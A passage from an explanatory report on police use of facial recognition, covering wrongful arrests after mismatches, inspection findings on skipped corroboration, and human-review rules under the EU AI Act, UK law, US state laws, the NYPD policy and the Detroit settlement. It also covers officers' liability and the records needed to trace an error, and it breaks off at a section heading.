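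Thames Valley Police made a similar mistake with Alvi Choudhury, the Southampton man whom the software matched to footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes. Officers arrested him at home in January 2026, about 100 miles from the burglary, and held him for nearly ten hours. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard. The Guardian reported that police had his photograph from an earlier arrest, when he had been the victim of an attack.

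The force said the arrest rested on the investigating officer's own visual assessment, made after the software's match. But the software had already picked Choudhury for his resemblance to the burglar. Phone or work records could have shown whether Choudhury was in Milton Keynes on the day of the burglary. If the case was too minor to justify getting them, an officer could have asked him to come in for an interview and bring his own evidence.

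### How often police skip the checks

In January 2025, The Washington Post published an investigation by Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer into whether cases like these were part of a wider pattern. Using police reports, court records and interviews, they found 23 American police departments with detailed enough records of how officers had used facial recognition. In 15 of these departments, in 12 states, police had arrested people identified by the software without any other evidence linking them to the crime. Most of the departments had policies that forbade this.

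Some of the police reports presented the software's result as certain. One called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief. The reporters also reviewed eight known wrongful arrests, including those of Robert Williams, Woodruff and Gatlin, and concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the eight people with basic work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos. In one case, the culprit had left fingerprints and DNA at the scene.

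The investigation shows that the practice was not confined to one or two departments, but 15 out of 23 is not a national rate. Departments with detailed records may differ from the rest, and one uncorroborated arrest was enough to put a department among the 15. Some detectives may also have made checks they never recorded. The figure is based on arrests without corroboration, many of which may have been of the right person.

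In England and Wales, the main evidence is a review of retrospective searches that the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published on 11 November 2026. The government had asked the inspectorate, supported by the Forensic Science Regulator, to find out whether the software's bias had affected anyone, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament. The review covered police forces and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, and included an audit of how people used the search system.

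Bot Mutiny reports that the auditors found users searching with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. Inspectors also found that some investigators "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before they acted on a possible match. The same inspection found that some people did not know that a match is intelligence and not evidence. Training can correct that misunderstanding, but an investigator who knows the rule and still skips the enquiries needs a supervisor who asks what else links the person to the crime.

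The failings can also add up within one case. An unsuitable image makes a wrong candidate more likely, and an investigator who then makes too few enquiries is less likely to notice the error. If the force keeps no proper record, nobody can find the mistake later. CaraComp reports that inspectors found police did not always log their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect without any record of the reason. Missing records also make it hard to answer the government's question about bias, because the force can't trace the people affected.

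The inspectorate used phrases such as "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", so its findings show that the safeguards sometimes fail but not how often. Pete Fussey, the former police adviser, said the report gave examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

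A year earlier, the Home Office had been more confident, reporting in its *Summary* of the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database that the police trusted their existing training and procedures to protect people from the software's bias. The inspection undermines that confidence, since a check can't protect the public when investigators don't carry it out. The inspectorate itself had earlier urged forces to make full use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Fuller use means more searches and more leads, each of which needs an investigator's time.

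Many forces also struggle with the basic detective work that corroboration depends on. By September 2026, HMICFRS had assessed 13 forces under its new inspection system and rated none of them good at investigating crime. Four were adequate, seven required improvement and two were inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026). These ratings cover all kinds of investigation, so they don't show how officers handle facial matches. But a force that often fails to make basic enquiries in other cases is unlikely to make them reliably after a match.

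Audits by the Information Commissioner's Office also found that forces complied with data protection law less well in retrospective searching than in live recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The regulator asked for better training, senior oversight and records, and for checks that search images come from appropriate sources. Live recognition has attracted more public attention and more lawsuits, which may be why forces have documented it more carefully.

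### Counting wrongful arrests

The Washington Post counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Trevis Williams, Lipps, Dillon and Nick bring the total to at least 12. Choudhury's is the best-known British case. There are certainly other cases that reporters and lawyers have not found.

To find out how risky an arrest after a match is, police would need to know

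rate of wrongful arrest = innocent people arrested after a match ÷ all people arrested after a match

Neither number is available. Police forces publish how many searches they run, but most searches do not end in an arrest. Many innocent people never learn that facial recognition led police to them, since American police and prosecutors rarely disclose it. If prosecutors quietly drop a case for lack of evidence, it may never be counted.

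The known wrongful arrests are also a skewed sample. Most of these people had a good alibi, an obvious physical difference from the culprit or a determined lawyer. Someone who looks like the burglar and was home alone on the night of the burglary would find it much harder to prove that the software was wrong. Some people in that position may have pleaded guilty to get out of jail. The known cases may therefore exaggerate how easily police could clear the people they wrongly arrest.

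In the year to March 2026, about 215,600 retrospective searches in Britain returned at least one possible match. If one in 10,000 of these had led to the arrest of an innocent person, there would have been about 22 wrongful arrests, and at one in 1,000 there would have been about 216. The publicly known cases are not enough to determine which rate is closer to the true one, or to rule out a much lower rate.

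The government disclosed the software's bias in December 2025. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, then said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case. It attributed this more to luck than to design, according to DIGIT. Choudhury's arrest followed within weeks, although a single mistaken match isn't enough to show that bias caused it.

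A force with few matches could find out much more by following each one to its outcome. Almost 98% of Police Scotland's searches of the national database produced no match or intelligence lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. The force made about 3,800 searches in a year, so fewer than 100 produced a lead. For each lead, staff could record whether police arrested the person, what other evidence they had and whether the match was right. Larger forces could do the same with a random sample.

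### Matches that led to the right person

Facial recognition has also helped police find the right person in many cases. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) gives the example of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. South Wales Police searched using CCTV images, including footage from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021. The factsheet also cites a study by the same force in which identifications took about 14 days without the software and usually minutes with it.

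That speed can protect other potential victims, and it leaves more time for corroboration. If a force finds a name two weeks sooner, it can take a day or two to check it. In the Walters case, the footage from the bus showed the attacker's face and also where the attacker had been and when. Detectives could compare those details with what they learned about their suspect.

Police sometimes have nearly all their other evidence before they run a facial recognition search. In June 2018, a gunman killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland. Officers arrested a man at the scene, but he refused to identify himself and his fingerprint results were slow. A search of the state's photographs identified him as Jarrod Ramos, who later pleaded guilty. Because he was already in custody, a wrong match would have given police the wrong name for a while but would not have led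 them to arrest an innocent stranger.

A search can also clear someone. Prosecutors in Florida accused Andrew Conlyn of vehicular homicide after a 2017 car crash killed his friend. Conlyn said the friend had been driving. A passer-by had pulled Conlyn out of the passenger seat, but police had not taken the man's name, and the only record of him was an officer's body-camera footage. Years later, Conlyn's lawyer gained access to Clearview AI's software and used it to find the man. He confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

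In Conlyn's case, the match gave the lawyer the name of a possible witness but did not show who had been driving, so the lawyer still had to ask the man what he had seen. If the software had returned a lookalike, the lawyer would have discovered the mistake in the first conversation, because someone who was not there could not have described the crash.

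## Rules that require a human check

Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, Angela Lipps and Alvi Choudhury after at least one person had compared the faces in each case. A law that only required someone to look at the match would not have prevented these arrests. Some laws go further and require the reviewer to be competent, to work independently, to have the authority to reject a match, or to keep a record. Others forbid police from acting "solely" on the software's result.

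### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classifies software that identifies people at a distance as high-risk. The category includes retrospective searches and any live recognition the Act allows. A phone scan may fall outside these rules if the person being scanned actively takes part.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. *Article 26* requires police to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires reviewers to pass a test. A force could cite a short course as proof of competence, even though the half-day course that Towler and colleagues studied made no difference to accuracy.

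The Act's strictest rule bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to police, immigration or border authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so governments can exempt the officials whose mistakes are most likely to lead to someone's detention.

Where the rule does apply, it may not require much. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and an automatic log of both confirmations can be enough. A second reviewer could probably comply by clicking "confirm" after seeing a colleague's answer, which would remove most of the benefit of a second check.

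The Act also forbids police from making a decision with an "adverse legal effect", such as an arrest, based solely on the output of a retrospective search. It does not specify how much more they need. A detective who looks at the two photographs and accepts the match could argue that the decision no longer rests solely on the output.

Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. However, they don't need authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception appears to cover the most common kind of search, in which police have footage of a crime and want to identify the suspect. Police must record every use in the case file, but Article 26 does not require the reviewer to explain why the faces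 match.

The rules for live recognition are stricter. Police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. They need prior authorisation. In urgent cases they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*.

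Most of the requirements for human review are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live recognition, including the ban on adverse decisions based solely on its output | 2 February 2025 |
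| Competent oversight, verification by two people, and the rules on retrospective searches | 2 December 2027 |
| The same high-risk rules for systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A force that installs a retrospective system in late 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before having to meet the Act's oversight rules. The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

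A 2016 EU directive on police data already forbids police from making decisions with adverse legal effects, such as arrests, solely by automated processing, unless a law authorises this and gives the person affected a right to human intervention.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

UK data protection law has a similar rule, which Parliament rewrote in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The restrictions apply to significant decisions, those with an adverse legal effect or a similarly serious one. An arrest would clearly qualify, but a brief conversation after a live alert might not.

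The 2025 Act made it easier for police to automate decisions that use ordinary personal data, but the limits remain tighter for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. Police can take a solely automated decision with sensitive data only if the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. They must normally tell the person about the decision and allow them to contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

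None of this applies if a person is meaningfully involved from the start. The Home Office's statement that facial recognition "is not automated decision making" is therefore a legal claim, and it is correct only if the officer's involvement is meaningful. The Act barely defines that word. Police must consider how far they relied on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations. European data protection regulators gave a more useful test in 2018 guidance on the EU's general data protection law. Under that test, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

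A reviewer who agrees with the software in 99% of cases could pass or fail this test, since good software is usually right. To tell which, a court would need to know whether the reviewer looked at the pictures, what else they knew, and whether anyone had ever penalised them for rejecting a match. Written reasons would help, but the 2025 Act removed the requirement for police to log their justification for looking at personal data. They must still log who looked at it and when. The civil liberties group Statewatch wants Parliament to reverse the changes, but its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* overstates the logging change by describing it as removing the requirement to keep logs.

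### The Bridges appeal

Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over two uses of live facial recognition in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arena in March 2018. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). One of the three concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies could affect people of different races and sexes. Bridges argued that the force had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased, without claiming that it was.

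Officers did not approach anyone until two people, including at least one police officer, had decided to act on the match. The High Court called this "an important failsafe" and told the force to take it into account when deciding whether it needed to investigate the software further.

The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why the failsafe did not satisfy the equality duty. First, the duty concerns how a public body makes its decisions, so good results from individual checks cannot replace a proper inquiry. Second, people make mistakes, and the judges pointed out that juries in criminal trials hear warnings about mistaken identification, especially of strangers. Third, Bridges's complaint was that the force had not obtained information about possible bias, and checking alerts did not provide it.

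The force did have figures from one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false. Of the false alerts, 124 were for men and 84 for women, and 98.5% were for people he classed as white north European. He concluded that he had seen no bias.

The court rejected this conclusion because Edgell did not know who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert. Women accounted for 40% of the false alerts. A woman was about a third less likely than a man to trigger a false alert if half of the passers-by were women, but about 2.7 times as likely if only a fifth were. The system had deleted the faces that did not trigger an alert almost immediately to protect people's privacy, so the force would have needed a separate test to find out.

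The supplier, NEC, said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details. The judges accepted that it might have commercial reasons for this, but held that the force still had to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias. Running a trial did not excuse the force from this duty, because a public body should be gathering this information during a trial.

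Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as a question of whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. The ruling puts much of this burden on the police, who can commission a test far more easily than a passer-by. But the ruling does not require them to stop using biased software. A force that investigates rigorously can decide how much weight to give the results, although separate laws against discrimination still apply.

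In 2025, the Home Office claimed that training keeps the software's bias out of investigations. This claim resembles the argument the Court of Appeal rejected. The main difference is that the Home Office had the software tested first.

### The UK government's plan for a new law

On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would replace the patchwork of rules with a specific law. The law would set out powers and obligations for police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The announcement followed a ten-week consultation, which drew 1,261 online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

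Under the plan, a statute would require police to use facial recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, in places where they believe wanted people could be present. A statutory code of practice would set detailed standards. A new independent regulator would take over the work of existing oversight bodies and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Police would also have to use software that has passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race.

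The Home Office announcement sets no comparable standard for the people who check matches. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who expects the technology to make people safer with "a real police officer making the final decision", legal safeguards and independent oversight. A week later, HMICFRS reported that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence. The new code could deal with this by requiring forces to test their reviewers as well as their software.

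William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, advises the government on these technologies and has observed live operations. In his response to the consultation, he asked for more than an officer's presence, calling for rules to stop policing from being "reduced to the automated execution of algorithmic outputs", as The Stack reported. His *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* also argues that voluntary standards and self-regulation cannot be relied on to protect human rights.

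Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked which safeguards will be in the statute and which in the code, how police will judge necessity and proportionality, what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice, and whether the regulator will have enough money and expertise. The first question matters for human review because a government can usually change a code more easily than a statute. The answers may come when ministers present the Police Reform Bill to Parliament.

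### State laws and the New York policy

American rules vary by state and city. Washington's 2020 law is unusual in defining what the reviewer must be able to do. When a public agency uses facial recognition to make a decision with legal effects, a trained person with the authority to alter the decision must carry out a "meaningful human review". Agencies must also test the software in realistic conditions before using it for such decisions. Police may not use a match as the only basis for probable cause, or search with a sketch.

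Maine's 2021 law focuses more on what happens before the search. Police must have probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the picture committed a serious crime, with exceptions such as identifying a missing or dead person. This makes them less likely to search for a customer who was only standing near a thief. They cannot run their own system and must ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau to search. The outside agency has less of a stake in the case than the detective, but the law does not specify how it should compare the faces.

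Maryland's 2024 law limits searches to certain crimes. Police can use a match to establish probable cause only if they also have independently obtained evidence. This is stricter than a ban on relying "solely" on the software, because a detective's own comparison of the same pictures should not count as independent evidence.

New York City relies mainly on the police department's own policy, which the NYPD revised in February 2026 to comply with a new city law. The policy requires three levels of review, by a trained investigator, colleagues and a supervisor. If the reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells staff to keep looking for a possible match. The NYPD does not seek a court's permission before searching.

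The order of the steps could also cause bias. The policy lists the requesting detective's check of the candidate's background before the peer review and the supervisor's approval. If staff follow this order and share what they find, the later reviewers could know about a candidate's criminal record when they compare the faces. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment suggests that this could affect whom they choose. The NYPD could avoid the problem by finishing all three comparisons before anyone looks into the candidate's background.

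| Rule | Who checks | Competence | Independence | Power to reject a match | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, retrospective search | Two people, unless the law exempts police | Required, but no set test | Separate checks, not necessarily blind | Required | Each use, in the police file |
| UK data protection law | At least one person, if a decision is not to count as automated | Not defined | Not required | Not defined | Who looked at the data and when |
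| Washington state law | At least one person | Training required | Not required | Required | Records of use |
| NYPD policy | Investigator, colleagues and supervisor | Training required | Colleagues may know the first answer | Supervisor can refuse approval | Report on each approved match |

None of these rules requires a reviewer to reach a measured level of accuracy or to make a comparison without knowing the software's answer.

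### The Detroit settlement

By 2019, Detroit's police already had a rule that a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest. The rule did not prevent Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest in 2023, because the detective also used a photo line-up. The June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit addressed this weakness by specifying what kind of evidence police need.

Police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented Williams, calls a line-up without such evidence "rigged", because the software has already picked someone who looks like the culprit. The rule would have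 blocked the line-ups that led to the arrests of Williams and Woodruff, unless detectives had first found other evidence against them.

The settlement also aims to end arrest warrants that rest on an unsubstantiated lead from the software, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). The police department's civil rights division had 180 days to audit past cases in which a facial recognition lead had preceded an arrest or a warrant. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires examiners and investigators to fill in forms for every search. Officers must receive training, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, according to Acker and O'Hara's *Williams v. City of Detroit* (2024). A judge can therefore intervene if the department ignores its own rules, which is rarely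 possible with an ordinary police policy.

Detroit police now rarely use facial recognition. They ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men, and only one produced a lead.

The settlement can't have caused the whole fall, because the fall began before 2024. The department had also changed its line-up and facial recognition policies after Woodruff's arrest, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. Bad publicity and lawsuits may have discouraged detectives, but the new rules also made a search less useful, since a detective can no longer move quickly from a match to a line-up and an arrest.

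With fewer searches, police have fewer chances to arrest a lookalike. The figures do not show whether reviewers became more accurate, or how many unsolved crimes a search could have helped to solve. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, welcomed the fall in searches and said the technology should be a last resort.

### Whether better rules are enough

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, doubts that rules like these can make a flawed tool safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, because they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and overrule it at the wrong times. He also argued that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. Officials can justify using a faulty or controversial tool by promising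 that a person will catch its errors, without having to fix the tool or show that the promise is realistic.

The High Court's decision in Bridges is an example of what Green describes. The judges treated the officers' check as a reason the force might not need to investigate the software, although nobody had shown how well the officers caught its mistakes.

The evidence for Green's first argument is more mixed in facial recognition. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers caught about four-fifths of even the hardest false matches, so a human check can prevent many errors. Green could reply that this does not justify relying on the check without measuring how well it works, since officers have worse pictures, less time and more trust in the software than the volunteers had.

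He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could go ahead. A police force would have to test its own reviewers with realistic false matches before it bought the software, and publish the results.

Others think more precise rules can make police use acceptable. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), a response from a research project at Northumbria University, proposes sorting police uses into low, medium and high risk. A high-risk use would need certified technology and a regulator's prior permission. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* recommends a system modelled on the AI Act, with a short list of lawful purposes and independent authorisation. In *Response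 to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) prefers a general statute with detailed secondary rules for specific uses, which the government could update as technology changes.

These proposals partly answer Green because they move some of the responsibility from the officer looking at the match to institutions. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, AI governance specialists likewise warn that oversight cannot solve every problem and depends on the reviewer's training and authority. The remaining disagreement is mostly about proof that reviewers catch false matches. Certified software and an authorised purpose do not show this, so a regulator that accepted Green's argument would also ask for reviewers' error rates.

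Detroit's settlement depends less on the reviewer's accuracy. If both the software and the reviewer pick the wrong person, police still need independent evidence before they can hold a line-up. Such a rule can fail too, since most of the 15 departments that The Washington Post found making uncorroborated arrests had policies against such arrests. Someone outside the investigation therefore needs the power to refuse a warrant or a line-up when the evidence is missing.

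Supporters of a ban argue that even a perfectly accurate reviewer would not make live facial recognition less intrusive. The cameras scan everyone who passes, almost all of whom police have no reason to identify, and the scan has already happened by the time an officer sees an alert. The European Parliament supported a full ban on live recognition in public places in June 2023, before it accepted a compromise with national governments on the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

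Banning only live recognition would not have prevented the known wrongful arrests in Detroit, Fargo or Southampton, which all followed retrospective searches. Some campaigners therefore oppose every police use. The ACLU calls police use of facial recognition "in any form" deeply problematic, even though it negotiated the Detroit rules. Williams told reporters he was glad of the new safeguards, but "what we would like for them to do is not use it at all", according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

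A complete ban would also stop searches that help police find dangerous people quickly, as in the case of Craig Walters. Supporters of a ban have to show that the harm it prevents is greater than this loss. That is hard to do without the missing data on wrongful arrests, which defenders of the technology also need to show that its benefits outweigh its errors.

Bans can also be hard to enforce if officers can turn to forces that aren't covered. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin, Texas, had asked other police forces to run searches for them.

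## Who answers for a wrong identification

When one police force runs a search for another, the officer who makes the arrest may not know which picture the analyst used or how many candidates the software returned. Similar problems can occur within a single force, where an analyst picks a candidate, a detective investigates, a supervisor approves the work, and a prosecutor or judge may approve a warrant. If the match is wrong, each of them can say that catching the error was someone else's job.

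The analyst can say that they reported the match only as a lead, as the Michigan examiner did in Robert Williams's case. The detective can reply that a trained analyst chose the candidate and a judge signed the warrant. The supervisor and the judge can say that they relied on the detective's account. The force can point to its policy against arrests based on a match alone, and the supplier can point to the instruction in its manual to check the results.

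American law makes some of these people hard to sue. Judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, and prosecutors over their decisions to bring charges. Under federal civil rights law, a city is liable only if its own policy, custom or poor training caused the violation, not simply because it employed the officer who made the arrest. A good written policy can therefore protect a city even when its officers do not follow it, which leaves the individual officer as the main person to sue.

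In England and Wales, the chief constable is liable for wrongs that officers commit in the course of their work. Someone who sues over an arrest doesn't have to work out which officer made the mistake, and the police have to prove that the arrest was lawful. But arresting an innocent person can be lawful if the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

Robert Dillon's lawsuit over his arrest in Florida shows how many parties can be sued over a single match. In June 2026, he sued the City of Jacksonville Beach, its lead investigator, a Jacksonville sergeant who allegedly ran the search, and two county sheriffs, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)* (2026). One was the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs a face-search system that other Florida forces use. The ACLU of Florida's original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach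 Complaint* (2026) names him as a defendant, but the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) does not. Neither version names a software supplier as a defendant.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a lawsuit proceed against a detective accused of relying solely on facial recognition. Police in Florence had arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a search matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

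Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint alleges that Kilmer did not properly investigate or verify who the suspect was.

Both claims depend on whether Kilmer had probable cause, meaning enough facts for a reasonable person to believe the suspect had committed a crime. This standard requires more than a hunch but much less than the proof needed for a conviction. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

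Facial recognition software only compares faces, so it doesn't determine whether someone committed a crime. But in a cheque fraud, the person the bank's camera recorded presenting the cheque is usually the culprit, so a correct match would nearly solve the case. A detective might therefore ask why a match from accurate software isn't enough, when police sometimes make arrests on the word of a single witness.

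The detective can't tell how likely a particular facial recognition match is to be right, because that depends partly on how often the people police search for are in the database. A witness, unlike the software, can explain what they saw and answer the detective's follow-up questions.

Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. This American doctrine protects officials from damages unless they violated a constitutional right so clearly established at the time that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. Officers often win because no earlier court has condemned closely similar conduct. Meredith in effect treated the ban on arrests without probable cause as clear enough to cover a fairly new technology.

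When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so nobody has yet established what Kilmer did. He may be able to show that he had other evidence, and he can ask for immunity again once both sides have exchanged evidence. Officers can usually appeal a refusal of immunity before trial. Other federal judges don't have to follow Meredith's decision, although they may find it persuasive.

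The ruling may not help people whom police arrested after a match and one weak additional check. Detectives in the cases of Porcha Woodruff and Christopher Gatlin held line-ups, and the Fargo detective compared pictures of Angela Lipps with pictures of the suspect. In a similar case, a detective could argue that the arrest rested on more than the software. A court would then have to decide whether a second judgement about the same resemblance counts as corroboration.

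According to the complaint, the Florence force's policy treats a match only as a lead. This may help Osorio show that Kilmer should have known better, but an officer can break a policy without violating the Constitution. Under a template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a breach can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. For claims under Kentucky law, officers have a separate immunity that protects them unless the claimant shows bad faith, as Wallentine explains in *Good Faith, Bad Faith, and Qualified Immunity*.

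### A mistaken arrest without a remedy

David Sosa's case shows how officers can escape liability after jailing the wrong man, although it did not involve facial recognition. In 2018, deputies in Martin County, Florida, stopped Sosa and found an old Texas warrant for another man of the same name. Sosa told them that his date of birth and other details did not match the wanted man's, and that the county had made the same mistake with him before, but he still spent three days in jail.

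The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, ruled against him in 2023. It relied largely on *Baker v. McCollan*, a 1979 Supreme Court decision under which officers don't have to investigate every claim of mistaken identity and the Constitution does not guarantee "error-free" investigations. According to *Examining the Eleventh Circuit's Decision Concerning Detention of Arrestees* (2023), the ruling implies that the Fourteenth Amendment does not protect people from a few days' detention on a valid warrant.

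The deputies in Sosa's case had a valid warrant for a real suspect but mistook one man for another. Osorio, by contrast, argues that the detective had no adequate reason to suspect him at all. A valid warrant may therefore give a detective who arrests someone after a facial match much more protection from a lawsuit. Dillon's case is also in Florida, so his lawyers have a strong reason to challenge the warrant itself.

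### What the judge was told

A warrant usually protects the officer who asked for it, because a judge has separately found probable cause. It offers less protection if the officer lied to the judge or recklessly left out important facts. A court can then correct the application and ask whether it would still have justified a warrant. This prevents officers from shifting the blame to a judge they misled.

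Dillon's lawyers make this argument, alleging that the warrant application relied on a false match and a photo line-up tainted by that match, and that police kept important facts from the judge. The ACLU's *Amicus Brief* (2024) in a New Jersey wrongful-arrest case likewise accuses officers of knowingly or recklessly withholding such facts.

An Ohio murder case raises the same problem for a search warrant. On 14 February 2024, a man robbed and fatally shot someone in a Cleveland street. A camera recorded the shooting, but not clearly enough to identify anyone, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Police then found footage from a nearby shop of a man who fitted the killer's description, and a state intelligence group searched for him with Clearview AI's software.

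The facial recognition search returned several people, including Qeyeon Tolbert. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns About Use Facial Recognition Technology*, the detective's warrant application did not reveal that police had used facial recognition. The trial judge barred prosecutors from using the evidence obtained with the warrant, and they appealed. The ACLU of Ohio still listed the case as active in December 2025.

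Without that information, the judge who issued the warrant could not see that the case against Tolbert depended on two uncertain identifications. The man in the shop had to be the killer, and Tolbert had to be the man in the shop. To use invented figures, if each identification was 80% likely to be right and their errors were unrelated, the chance that both were right would be 64%. A judge who did not know about the software's search could not have asked about the second identification.

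American courts often admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert Brief*, from an association of criminal defence lawyers and its allies, argues that this exception should not apply here because the detective made false statements intentionally or recklessly. Clearview tells police not to use its results as evidence in court. That disclaimer helps protect the company, but a judge who doesn't know about the search can't take the disclaimer into account.

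### Records that show where the error began

To find out who made a mistake, an investigator has to reconstruct what each person saw and decided. A report that contains only the probe image and the chosen candidate isn't enough, because it leaves out the other candidates.

| Record | Problem it can reveal | Whose decision it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original footage, probe image and every edit | A poor or altered picture | The person who chose the image |
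| Database searched, software version and match threshold | Settings likely to return strangers | The force and its supplier |
| Full candidate list, with ranks and similarity scores | Other strong lookalikes, or a low-ranked choice | The analyst |
| Each reviewer's conclusion, reasons and prior information | A weak comparison, or a second reviewer who copied the first | The reviewers and their supervisor |
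| Later enquiries and the warrant application | Missing checks or omitted facts | The detective, supervisor and prosecutor |

Reviewers need to give specific reasons for a match. "Same nose and eyes" could describe thousands of pairs of faces, whereas a note that a scar appears in the same place in both pictures gives another examiner something to check. Reviewers should write down their reasons before they learn whether the candidate has an alibi, because hindsight can change how sure they remember being.

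Forces also need to record searches that return no candidate. Suppose a detective searches with five frames from the same video, and only the last search returns a candidate. If the detective records only that search, the match will look stronger than it is.

Keeping all these records intrudes on the privacy of the people on the candidate list, most of whom are innocent. Deleting the list immediately would protect them but may destroy evidence that someone wrongly identified needs. A force could instead keep the list after the review and allow access only for an appeal, a complaint or an audit.

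### What defendants can obtain

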